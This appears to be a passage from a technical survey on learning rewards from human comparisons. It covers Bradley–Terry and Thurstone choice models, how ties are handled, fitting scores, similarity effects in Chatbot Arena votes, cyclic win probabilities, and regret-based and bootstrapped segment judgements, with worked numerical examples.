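$$P(i \succ j) = \int_0^\infty \gamma_i\, e^{-(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)t}\, dt = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)/\beta}}$$

The odds of preferring i over j are therefore γ_i to γ_j. If s_i = u_i/β is option i's score, the log-odds are s_i − s_j, which is the usual definition of the Bradley–Terry model.

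Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe a psychological argument for each distribution. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its errors tend towards a Gaussian. If it is the strongest of those stimuli, they tend towards a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus. This is a thin basis for choosing between the models, but the choice rarely matters much, because the fitted models are usually very similar. They differ mainly in how they treat surprising answers. At a gap where the Bradley–Terry model expects the judge to pick the worse option about once in 150 comparisons, a Thurstone model with a matching scale expects it about once in 900. One careless answer about an obvious pair therefore pulls harder on the Thurstone scores. (The ridge noise model, in which errors happen only when two utilities are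 close, is another choice of F.)

### Full rankings and ties

A judge may also pick the best of several options. R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom of 1959 leads to the formula

$$P(i \text{ from } S) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_{k\in S}\gamma_k},$$

where S is the set of options on offer. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model. Independent Gumbel errors produce the formula for sets of any size, and *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) credits McFadden with proving the converse in 1974.

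The Plackett–Luce model applies the formula repeatedly to build a ranking. The judge picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. For three policies, the version that Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives is

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_B+\gamma_C}\times\frac{\gamma_B}{\gamma_B+\gamma_C}$$

With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, this is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%.

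The 2011 method splits a ranking into pairs instead. A ranking of 39 demonstrations yields 741 pairs, but in the Plackett–Luce model it consists of only 38 choices. The pairs are not independent, because a ranking rules out cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) that separate comparisons could form. Treating them as 741 independent answers in a probability model would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

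Ties need an extra parameter. Rao and Kupper suggested in 1967 that the judge calls a tie when the perceived gap is below a threshold, ln θ, where θ is greater than 1:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\theta\gamma_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,\gamma_i\gamma_j}{(\gamma_i+\theta\gamma_j)(\gamma_j+\theta\gamma_i)}$$

This resembles the tie rule for the maze, except that here the judge perceives the gap with noise. Davidson's model of 1970 sets the three probabilities in proportion instead:

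$$P(i \succ j) : P(j \succ i) : P(\text{tie}) = \gamma_i : \gamma_j : \nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}$$

With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models predict that a judge will call two equally good policies a tie a third of the time. They disagree when one policy is stronger. With strengths of 4 and 1, the predictions are:

| Model | Stronger policy wins | Tie | Weaker policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
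| Davidson, ν = 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |

Among decisive answers, the odds are still 4 to 1 in Davidson's model but 6 to 1 in Rao and Kupper's. This difference matters when ties are discarded. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards them and ranks robot policies by fitting a plain Bradley–Terry model to the decisive answers from people's comparisons of simulated runs. The estimated gaps between policies are then unbiased if judges follow Davidson's model, but exaggerated if judges use a threshold, as in Rao and Kupper's model.

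Another option is to count a tie as half a win for each side. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) proposes this for an arena in which users compare AI agents that operate computers. Half-wins pull the odds towards even. In the example, where the strengths are 4 to 1, the odds become 2.5 to 1 under Davidson's model and 3.5 to 1 under Rao and Kupper's.

With fewer ties, the effect can be negligible. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses 303 Vienna students' preferences among six universities, with ties making up 6% to 22% of the answers for each pair. London scored 0.982 above Stockholm when ties counted as half-wins, and 0.998 above in a Thurstone model with a tie threshold. The other scores changed even less.

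### Fitting the scores

A choice model assigns a probability to every answer the judge has given. If the answers are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product, and its logarithm is a sum. Maximum likelihood fitting looks for the scores that make this sum as large as possible. With a separate score for each policy, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i\ne j} n_{ij}\,\log F(s_i - s_j),$$

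where n_ij is the number of times the judge preferred i to j. From here on F refers to scores, so it is either the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) or Φ.

A linear utility, which also covers policies that no judge has seen, calculates the score from a description such as the histogram μ:

$$\ell(w) = \sum_{i \succ j} \log F\big(w\cdot(\mu_i-\mu_j)\big),$$

with one term for each comparison. For the Bradley–Terry model, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between descriptions. A neural network can replace the weighted sum. If U_ω(τ) is the output of a network with weights ω for run τ, the log-likelihood is

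$$\ell(\omega) = \sum \log F\big(U_\omega(\tau^+) - U_\omega(\tau^-)\big),$$

where the judge preferred τ⁺ to τ⁻.

The log-likelihoods for separate scores and for linear utilities are concave, meaning that they never curve upwards. For the logistic function F, the second derivative of log F is −F(1 − F), which is always negative, and log Φ is also concave. A score difference is linear in the parameters, and a concave function of a linear function is concave, as is a sum of concave functions. An algorithm that climbs until the slope is zero has therefore reached the best possible fit. The log-likelihood is concave in the scores s but not in the strengths γ, because a loss to an opponent of strength 1, for example, contributes −log(γ + 1), which curves upwards. Jangir and colleagues fit their scores on the logarithmic scale for this reason.

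A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the argument that the log-likelihood is concave fails. Renumbering the hidden neurons of an optimal network gives a different set of weights that fits equally well. If the log-likelihood were concave, the average of the two sets would fit at least as well, but it usually gives a much worse network. Gradient ascent can still find a good utility function, but it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

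For separate Bradley–Terry scores, the slope has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = W_i - \sum_{j\ne i} N_{ij}\,F(s_i-s_j)$$

W_i is the number of comparisons policy i has won, and N_ij is the number of comparisons between policies i and j. The sum is the number of wins the current scores predict for policy i. At the maximum, every policy's predicted wins equal its actual wins.

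Gradient ascent raises the scores of policies that have won more than predicted and lowers the others. Newton's method also uses the curvature and needs few steps. In an invented example with five agents and 211 votes, Kovuru and Jannu needed five. A still simpler method dates back to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1929. It repeats the update

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow W_i \Big/ \sum_{j\ne i} \frac{N_{ij}}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}$$

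until the strengths settle. Hunter explains that each update maximises a simpler function that touches the log-likelihood at the current strengths and lies below it everywhere else. The log-likelihood therefore can't fall. The strengths converge to a unique answer, apart from a common factor, provided that no group of policies has won all its comparisons with the rest.

A linear utility often has no unique maximum, because the clusters far outnumber the demonstrations. As in the large-margin problem, a penalty on ||w||² selects one of the solutions.

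### Three policies and thirty comparisons

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three policies, A, B and C, ten times. A beats B in 7 comparisons, B beats C in 6, and A beats C in 8. The log-odds are ln(7/3) = 0.85 for A against B, ln(6/4) = 0.41 for B against C, and ln(8/2) = 1.39 for A against C.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for A against C must equal the log-odds for A against B plus those for B against C, because (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) = s_A − s_C. The sum is 0.85 + 0.41, or 1.25 before rounding, which implies that A should beat C 78% of the time. The judge preferred A 80% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three results exactly. Chance could easily produce this mismatch, because with ten comparisons per pair, the standard error of the difference in log-odds is 1.23, about nine times the difference observed. The judge would have to make about 3,400 comparisons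 per pair before a mismatch of this size would be two standard errors from zero.

Maximum likelihood spreads the mismatch over the three pairs. A has 15 wins, B has 9 and C has 6. If all strengths start at 1, Zermelo's update gives A a strength of 15/(10/2 + 10/2) = 1.5, and the same calculation gives B 0.9 and C 0.6. The log of A's strength over C's is then 0.92. The next two updates raise it to 1.16 and 1.25, and it settles at 1.33. With C's score set to 0, the results under both links are:

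| | Observed | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| Score of B | | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| A beats B, out of 10 | 7 | 7.09 | 7.07 |
| B beats C, out of 10 | 6 | 6.09 | 6.07 |
| A beats C, out of 10 | 8 | 7.91 | 7.93 |

The Thurstone scores are in units of the standard deviation of the difference between two errors. The Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.63 times as large only because they use a different unit. Both models place B a third of the way from C to A, and their predictions differ by at most 0.02 wins in ten.

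The Bradley–Terry scores depend only on how many comparisons each policy won and how often each pair was compared. Suppose A had beaten B 6 times, B had beaten C 5 times and A had beaten C 9 times. The totals would still be 15, 9 and 6, so the scores would be the same, but they would fit the individual results much worse. This is a reason to check the predictions for each pair as well as the scores. The Thurstone scores would change slightly, because that model weights the pairs differently.

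### Returns or only an order

The zero point of the scores is still a convention, such as setting one policy's score to 0 or making all scores sum to 0. Cattelan concludes that a judge who likes every option and a judge who dislikes every option can therefore give identical answers, and that scores from two separate studies are comparable only if the studies share at least one option.

The unit is a convention too. The probabilities depend on (u_i − u_j)/β, so doubling all the utilities and the noise together leaves them unchanged. Usually β is set to 1, which measures utility in units of the judge's noise. The noise level is still real, and the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* lecture warns that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". Suppose a second judge sees the same utilities in policies A, B and C but has twice as much noise. A would then beat C about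 66% of the time instead of 79%, and the fitted gap would shrink from 1.33 to 0.67. The second judge's answers could not show whether the policies were closer together or the judge was less careful. Converting the scores to the Elo scale used in chess doesn't help, because it only multiplies them by 173.7, putting A 231 points above C for the first judge and 116 for the second.

The spacing between these scores comes from how often the judge prefers each policy, unlike in the large-margin method. If the judge's utility is the return, the noise is equally strong for every pair, and F has roughly the right shape, then each score is the return divided by a constant, plus another constant. Averaging such scores then ranks policies with uncertain outcomes the same way as averaging their returns. Two policies with known returns are enough to convert the other scores to returns. If C has a return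 of 300 and A has a return of 700, B's score of 0.44 out of 1.33 corresponds to a return of about 433.

These conditions are strict. The shape of F matters most when one option nearly always wins. Win rates of 60% and 99% correspond to Bradley–Terry gaps of 0.41 and 4.60, a ratio of 11 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 in the Thurstone model. If the noise also varies from pair to pair, the spacing between the estimated returns may be badly wrong.

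The estimated order of the policies is more robust to the choice of noise model than the estimated sizes of the return differences. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of total wins. This order is correct, apart from chance, if the better of any two policies wins their direct comparisons more often than not and also does better against every other policy. A claim that one policy's return is twice as far ahead as another's depends on the noise model, and so does any average over uncertain outcomes.

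### Near-copies and Luce's axiom

Luce's axiom implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers retold with buses. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a red bus or a train, and then a blue bus is added that differs only in colour. Luce's formula now gives each option a probability of one third, so adding the blue bus makes the commuter less likely to take the train. More plausibly, the probability of taking the train stays at one half and the two buses share the rest.

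*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) tested the same idea with paths of the kind a robot might follow. Online participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group also saw two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand path. Luce's formula predicts that the share going left should fall to 23%, but 41% of this group went left. The group had only 37 people, but chance would not readily explain a gap this large.

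This failure affects judges who rank several runs or pick the best of several. A judge who sees only two runs at a time has no third option to be distracted by. But comparisons of pairs still rely on the assumption that one score per option is enough, and near-copies can break that assumption too. Imagine two robot policies that differ only in how gently they put down a cup. Whatever else catches the judge's attention in the two runs affects both impressions equally and cancels out. The remaining noise is small, so the judge may prefer the gentler policy quite consistently even though its utility is only slightly higher. In the Thurstone model, a correlation ρ between the two errors changes the formula to

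$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

The best evidence for this effect comes from language models. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, and the site ranks the models with Bradley–Terry scores. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million of these votes on 129 models in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, but their results against the other models they had both faced implied only 60.3%.

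To measure the effect overall, they multiplied the score gap by a factor k that depends on how closely two models are related, with k = 1 for unrelated models:

$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)$$

The estimates of k were 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. This factor corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.47 if the errors of unrelated models are uncorrelated. Newer votes from 2025 gave weaker but consistent estimates of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17.

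Bakshi and colleagues considered several other explanations. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a factor of 0.99, so the timing of the votes probably isn't responsible. The treatment of ties matters more. Voters called a tie more often for related models, and including all ties with a Davidson model lowered the factor for versions from 1.37 to 1.21. Whether the errors within a single vote are correlated, or different voters care about different qualities that related models share, can't be determined from the data.

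These votes can be used to test whether log-odds add up along a chain, but not whether a third option changes the odds, because voters see only two answers at a time. To test the effect of a third option, Bakshi and colleagues had four language models judge sets of three answers. When the third answer came from a sibling of one of the first two models, instead of from an unrelated model of similar strength, the log-odds between those two shifted by 0.10 in favour of the model without a sibling in the set, as the bus example predicts. Within individual prompts the shift was only 0.03, which could be chance. Luce's axiom may therefore fail partly because sibling models do well on the same prompts, rather than because of how a judge compares three particular answers.

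The errors in the scores hardly affect the Chatbot Arena ranking. Correcting for them moved no model by more than three places, mainly because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The robot policies in RobotArena ∞ are probably safer still, since they came from six independent laboratories. (One score per policy also ignores differences between tasks, which RoboArena's model takes into account.)

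A search for better policies is more exposed to this problem because it often makes small changes to the best policy so far. In the 2012 version of the four-step loop, the judge compares each new demonstration only with the current best. If near-copies of robot policies behave like near-copies of language models, each small improvement would look larger than it is, and adding up the gaps along a chain of improvements would exaggerate how often the latest policy would beat the first.

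### Models that allow for similarity

The remedies all give similar options some shared noise. The nested logit model sorts options into groups, called nests, and gives each nest a number λ between 0 and 1. For two options from the same nest, the log-odds are (s_i − s_j)/λ, so a smaller λ makes the judge more decisive. Bakshi and colleagues note that their factor k equals 1/λ when there are only two options. With three or more, the model also predicts that adding a near-copy of an option mainly reduces how often the original is chosen.

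Nests suit models that come in families, but robot behaviours may vary continuously. Bobu and colleagues instead divide the weight that Luce's formula gives each path by a measure of how many similar paths are available. In their experiment, this method predicted that 47.5% of people would still go left after the extra paths appeared. The observed share was 41%, which is consistent with the prediction, but a group of 37 people is too small to confirm it.

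The mixed logit model lets the judge's weights vary. For policies with histograms μ_i and μ_j, it averages the Bradley–Terry formula over a distribution p(w):

$$P(i \succ j) = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(\mu_i-\mu_j)}}\; p(w)\, dw$$

If the weights vary by a random amount δ around their average, they add an error of δ·(μ_i − μ_j) to the comparison. This error shrinks as the histograms become more alike. Halving the difference between two histograms halves both the average gap and this error, so if there were no other noise, the judge would be just as consistent about the smaller difference as about the larger one.

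All of these models are harder to fit. The log-likelihood may no longer be concave once the algorithm estimates the scores and the noise together, and the mixed logit usually needs simulation to calculate its probabilities. Pairwise comparisons are also not enough to determine the full pattern of correlations between errors. A separate factor k for every pair could reproduce almost any set of win rates, so it would explain nothing. Bakshi and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting the models being compared into families before looking at the votes, which left only three factors to estimate. But when they applied factors from earlier votes to newer models, the improvement in the predicted odds was too small to establish.

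Comparing the near-copies directly may be simpler. In simulations based on their fitted model, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 decisive votes between a new version and its predecessor estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. If the new version is compared only with unrelated opponents, the plain Bradley–Terry estimate remains about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes are collected.

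## From judgements of single runs to the expected return of a policy

The examples of choice models left out differences between runs of the same policy. A judge usually watches only one run of each policy, so a policy can win most of its comparisons and still have the lower average return.

### When the better policy usually loses

Suppose policy A has a return of 5 in every run, while policy B has a return of 20 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an expected return of 8. A judge who always prefers the run with the higher return prefers B's run 40% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these judgements therefore scores B below A by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though B has the higher expected return. Collecting more comparisons makes the model more certain of this wrong order.

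B wins by 15 when it wins and loses by 5 when it loses, but each comparison counts the same. Surprisingly, the judge's mistakes can make the order correct. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with a noise level β of 5. The judge then prefers a return of 20 to a return of 5 in 95% of comparisons, and a return of 0 to a return of 5 in 27%, so B wins 54% overall. The order is correct whenever β is above about 3.2, because the judge makes more mistakes when the gap between returns is small than when it is large.

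Showing several runs of each policy also helps. If the judge sees two runs of each and prefers the higher total, B loses only when both of its runs fail, so it wins 64% of the time. With ten runs of each, it wins 83% of the time, but the judge then has to watch 20 runs and add up their value.

The opposite case is more worrying in robotics. A policy that is slightly faster in nine runs out of ten and breaks something in the tenth will win 90% of its comparisons with a slower but safe policy.

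In some common cases, ranking policies by expected return gives the same order as ranking them by how often they win comparisons. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) points out that if every run either succeeds or fails and ties count as half a win, a policy with success rate p beats one with success rate q with probability (1 + p − q)/2, so the policy with the higher success rate wins more often. The two orders also agree when returns are normally distributed. They can disagree only when the distributions of returns are lopsided or differ in shape.

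### Three policies that beat each other in a circle

Win probabilities may not even produce an order. Each of these policies has three equally likely returns:

| Policy | Possible returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| D | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| E | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A run of C and a run of D can be paired in nine equally likely ways. C's returns of 2 and 4 each beat only D's 1, and its 9 beats all three of D's returns, so C wins five of the nine pairings. D beats E and E beats C at the same rate.

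No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If a judge compares all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the policies equal scores. If the judge compares only C with D and D with E, the model ranks C first and predicts that C beats E 61% of the time, but C actually wins 44%. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the judge compares. Win counts can also stay the same when returns change greatly. For example, raising C's best return from 9 to 900 lifts its average to 302 without changing the result of any comparison.

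### Averaging a fitted utility

One response is to keep the average return as the target. An algorithm fits a utility function to individual runs, then averages that utility over each policy's runs. Every policy gets one number, so cycles can't occur. The large-margin method for ranked demonstrations works this way.

Error-free comparisons do not determine the spacing of the utilities, and the ranking of A and B depends on it. B ranks above A only if the estimated gap between 0 and 5 is less than 40% of the gap between 0 and 20. The true figure is 25%. If the algorithm spaces the three outcomes evenly, at 0, 1 and 2, as the large-margin method did in RiverSwim, B averages 0.8 and A scores 1, so the order is wrong again.

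*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes a robot that can take a safe action that earns 0, or a risky one that earns either r or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if r is more than 10, but a perfect judge of single runs gives the same answers whether r is 9 or 11. In utility theory, choices between lotteries (sets of outcomes with known probabilities) provide the scale that these answers lack. Comparing sets of runs is a rough version of choosing between lotteries.

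In principle, a judge's mistakes can be used to estimate the scale, but only if they are frequent enough to measure. With less noise (β = 1), the judge would prefer the safe run to the winning one about once in 8,100 comparisons if r is 9 and once in 60,000 if r is 11. Telling these rates apart would take impractically many comparisons. With more noise (β = 5), the rates are 14% and 10%, which a few thousand comparisons could easily distinguish.

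Comparisons of long runs can also help set the scale of utility. If utility is a sum of rewards and a judge prefers a run with three small successes to a run with one large success, the large success must be worth less than three small ones. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, note that the proportions of time spent in different states can replace the probabilities in a lottery. This approach doesn't help in the safe-or-risky task, where each run contains only one reward.

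### Racing policies by win probability

The other response is to give up the average and define the better policy as the one that wins more often. Busa-Fekete and colleagues build this definition into an evolutionary search. In each round, the search makes several random variants of its current policies and keeps the best few. Comparisons are enough for this because the search uses only the ranking of the variants, not their returns.

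A "race" decides which variants to keep:

1. The algorithm runs each candidate policy once.
2. It compares every run of one candidate so far with every run of another. The share of wins estimates the win probability, and a pair of runs that the judge can't rank counts as half a win for each side.
3. It puts a confidence interval around each estimate. Once the whole interval lies above or below one half, it treats that pair of policies as settled.
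4. It selects or discards a candidate when enough of its pairs are settled, and repeats the process with the candidates it still needs to test.

With K candidates, at most n_max runs of each and a permitted error probability of δ, the interval after n runs extends on each side of the estimate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta}}$$

Each pair of policies gives n² comparisons but only 2n independent runs, so the width of the interval is proportional to 1/√n. Showing that one policy is better than another therefore takes about three times as many runs when it wins five comparisons in nine as when it wins six in ten.

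To handle cycles, the race ranks each policy by the number of other policies it beats, known as its Copeland count. C, D and E each beat one other policy, so they tie. If a fourth policy loses to all three, the counts become 2, 2, 2 and 0. C, D and E are then the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every policy outside it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that members of this set always have higher counts than policies outside it. If the limit on runs is high enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the race keeps the whole set when there is room for it and otherwise keeps only members of it. But a Copeland count depends on which other policies are in the race, so adding a policy can change the order of two others.

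They also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, some random mixture of policies never loses more often than it wins. For the cycle, the robot could pick C, D or E with equal probability before each run. This mixture wins half its comparisons with each of the three. The proof treats the choice of policy as a two-player game, in which the player with the winning run scores a point, and uses the game's equilibrium as the mixture.

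Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the race on artificial data, where the task was to find the best five of ten random quantities. It needed fewer samples than a race that compared average values, usually with equal or better accuracy. However, they chose distributions for which ranking by wins and ranking by averages gave the same order, so the test shows only that racing by wins can be efficient.

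Their second test simulated cancer treatment. A policy set a patient's drug dose each month for six months. Higher doses shrank the tumour but were more toxic. A written rule served as the judge:

- A run in which the patient survived beat one in which the patient died.
- Two deaths could not be ranked.
- If both patients survived, one run was better only if it was at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size.

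After 10,000 simulated treatments, no other method did better on both toxicity and tumour size. In a version with a lower death rate, the two methods that learned from comparisons earned about as little numerical reward as random or constant doses, yet more of their patients survived than under any other method. Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that the reward did not capture the real objective. But the rule put survival first, while the reward only deducted 60 for a death, so the result reflects a difference in goals as well as in ways of combining runs.

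The race reduces the number of runs needed, but not the number of judgements. In the treatment test, it compared seven candidates with up to 100 runs each, which could require 210,000 comparisons in one round. A written rule can make these with little computation, but a person could not make that many. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate the judge, which would reintroduce the problem of fitting a model to a limited number of answers.

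Ranking by win probability would also put A above B, and the policy that sometimes breaks things above the safe one. Win probability makes most sense when the size of a difference between outcomes has no clear meaning, for example when one outcome is a patient's death. If a robot will repeat a task many times and its gains and losses add up, average return is the better target.

### Short segments and the sum of rewards

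Long runs take time to watch, so many methods ask people to compare segments, which are short extracts from runs. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people compared clips lasting one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. The study collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole runs, but used less than ten times as much human time.

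Single-frame clips required many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even the shortest clips, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which answering time grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

To fit a reward to the answers, they assumed that a judge compares partial returns, meaning the sums of the rewards within the segments. For segments σ₁ and σ₂,

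$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = F\Big(\sum_{t} r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_{t} r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big),$$

where F is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The judge is supposed to ignore anything that might happen after the segment ends.

People probably don't judge segments by partial return alone. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal six steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both partial returns are −2, so the formula predicts that the judge will choose at random. Knox and colleagues give an example in which the formula favours the wrong segment. One car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost nothing. Another car escapes a crash with a scrape, which loses it a little. The first car therefore has the higher partial return.

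If people do look ahead, an algorithm that assumes partial returns will assign reward to promising states themselves. This can be useful, as in the racing game Enduro, where people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. The resulting policy scored higher than one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. Marklund and Van Roy cite results with simulated robots as further evidence that people anticipate rewards. However, the learned reward they point to seems to have come from a test whose 1,400 comparisons were made by a program that added up the true reward in each clip, not by people. Enduro is therefore better evidence, although it is only one game.

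If judges compare partial returns, a constant added to every step's reward also can't be inferred from their answers about equally long segments. This matters when runs differ in length. In the example above, adding 2 changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return model performed catastrophically in tasks like this unless they added a special correction. The problem disappears if all runs have the same length, as they did in the 2017 experiments.

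### Judging decisions by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each segment departs from the best possible behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s onwards if the robot always acts as well as possible, and let Q\*(s,a) be the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

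and the judge prefers σ₁ with probability F(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)). If chance plays no part in the task, the sum simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

For the robot six steps from its goal, the segment that approaches the goal has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. The segment that moves away ends eight steps from the goal, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The formula now predicts that the judge will prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

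Regret also doesn't depend on luck. Suppose a robot can take action A or B at the start of a task. B has a regret of 0 and A has a regret of 3, the difference between their average returns. A judge who follows the regret model would usually prefer B's run even when it earned nothing. This removes the conflict between winning comparisons and having the higher average, but the judge has to know B's chance of success, which they can't learn from one run. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded.

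Regret comparisons have been proven to identify the best policies even if the judge never makes a mistake, given unlimited comparisons covering every pair of segments. The best actions are exactly those with a regret of 0, so segments made up of them rank highest.

Knox and colleagues tested the model on people using a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each step, depending on the road surface. Online participants learned the rules and played the game, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

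The regret model predicted these answers better than the partial-return model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where random guessing scores 0.69. At these losses, the regret model typically gave a probability of 57% to the answer a person chose, and the partial-return model gave it 54%. The difference is real but small, and most of the variation in people's answers remained unexplained. More direct evidence came from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where people's answers still correlated with how much each segment had improved the van's position.

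The regret model produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial-return model when trained on between about 18 and 90 answers, and both models always produced one with 180 or more. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model. Without these pairs, it led to a policy worse than moving at random.

The game had no chance events, so these results show that people look ahead but not that they disregard luck. The participants had also just learned the map and the rewards, which made regret easier to judge than it would be for an unfamiliar robot.

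### When the judge's expectations are wrong

A judge who looks ahead can be mistaken about what will happen. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a robot that should quickly reach a treasure on a grid. The judge wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, and so prefers a segment that heads left. An algorithm that knows the true map and assumes the judge compares segments by regret can fit this preference only by inferring a large reward at the left edge, which makes the judge's false belief part of the robot's goal.

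Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, which adds the judge's own estimate of the future to the rewards in the segment:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

V doesn't have to be correct, because the algorithm fits both r and V to the comparisons, then discards V and trains the robot on r alone. In the treasure example, the false belief leads to a high V at the left edge but doesn't affect r. In chess, V can account for a judge's preference for positions where the opponent has lost a queen, while r rewards only winning.

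Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated judges. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but only one believed it could pass through the outer walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both. However, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, even with only 25 states and judges who followed the model exactly. Learning was much slower when V varied more from state to state. Comparing only segments that end in the same state speeds up learning, because V then cancels out.

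They also worked out what happens when the judge follows one model and the algorithm assumes another. The table shows whether unlimited comparisons lead to a reward that matches the judge's goal:

| How the judge scores segments | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
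| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

(These results are for tasks that never end, where adding a constant to every reward makes no difference.)

The bootstrapped model includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. Assuming regret when the judge actually uses partial returns can produce a bad policy. Suppose a robot in a good state gets a reward slightly below zero for staying and exactly zero for moving, but moving takes it to a bad state where every step has a reward of -1. A judge who compares one-step segments only by the rewards within them slightly prefers moving. An algorithm that assumes regret treats this preference as evidence that moving is the better decision, so the robot leaves the good state.

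The assumption that the judge compares partial returns fails when the judge looks ahead. Suppose one action earns nothing but leads to a state that the judge values at 1, while another earns 0.5 but leads to a state valued at −1. The judge then scores the actions 1 and −0.5. If such pairs are common in the data, the algorithm gives the first action the higher reward, although its true reward is lower.

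The bootstrapped model is also limited because it assumes that the judge's expectations depend only on the state where a segment ends. But a person who has just watched a robot fumble may expect it to keep fumbling, even if it ends in a promising position. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling how a segment changes the judge's beliefs, but leave this for later work.

### From segments back to a policy's return

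Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that the judge imagines the robot continuing under the policy it is using now. This requires less knowledge than regret, since the judge doesn't need to know the best possible behaviour. For a segment of L steps, the judge's score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_L,a_L) + \xi\big],$$

where Q^π is the expected return from the last state and action under the current policy π, and ξ is the judge's error, which is never larger than some amount ν.

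The algorithm then estimates a return difference without fitting a reward function. Several judges compare the same two segments. If a share p̂ of them prefer the first, the estimated difference between the segments' scores is the log-odds, ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)). The algorithm averages these differences over many pairs, giving more weight to segments that the policy being evaluated is likely to produce.

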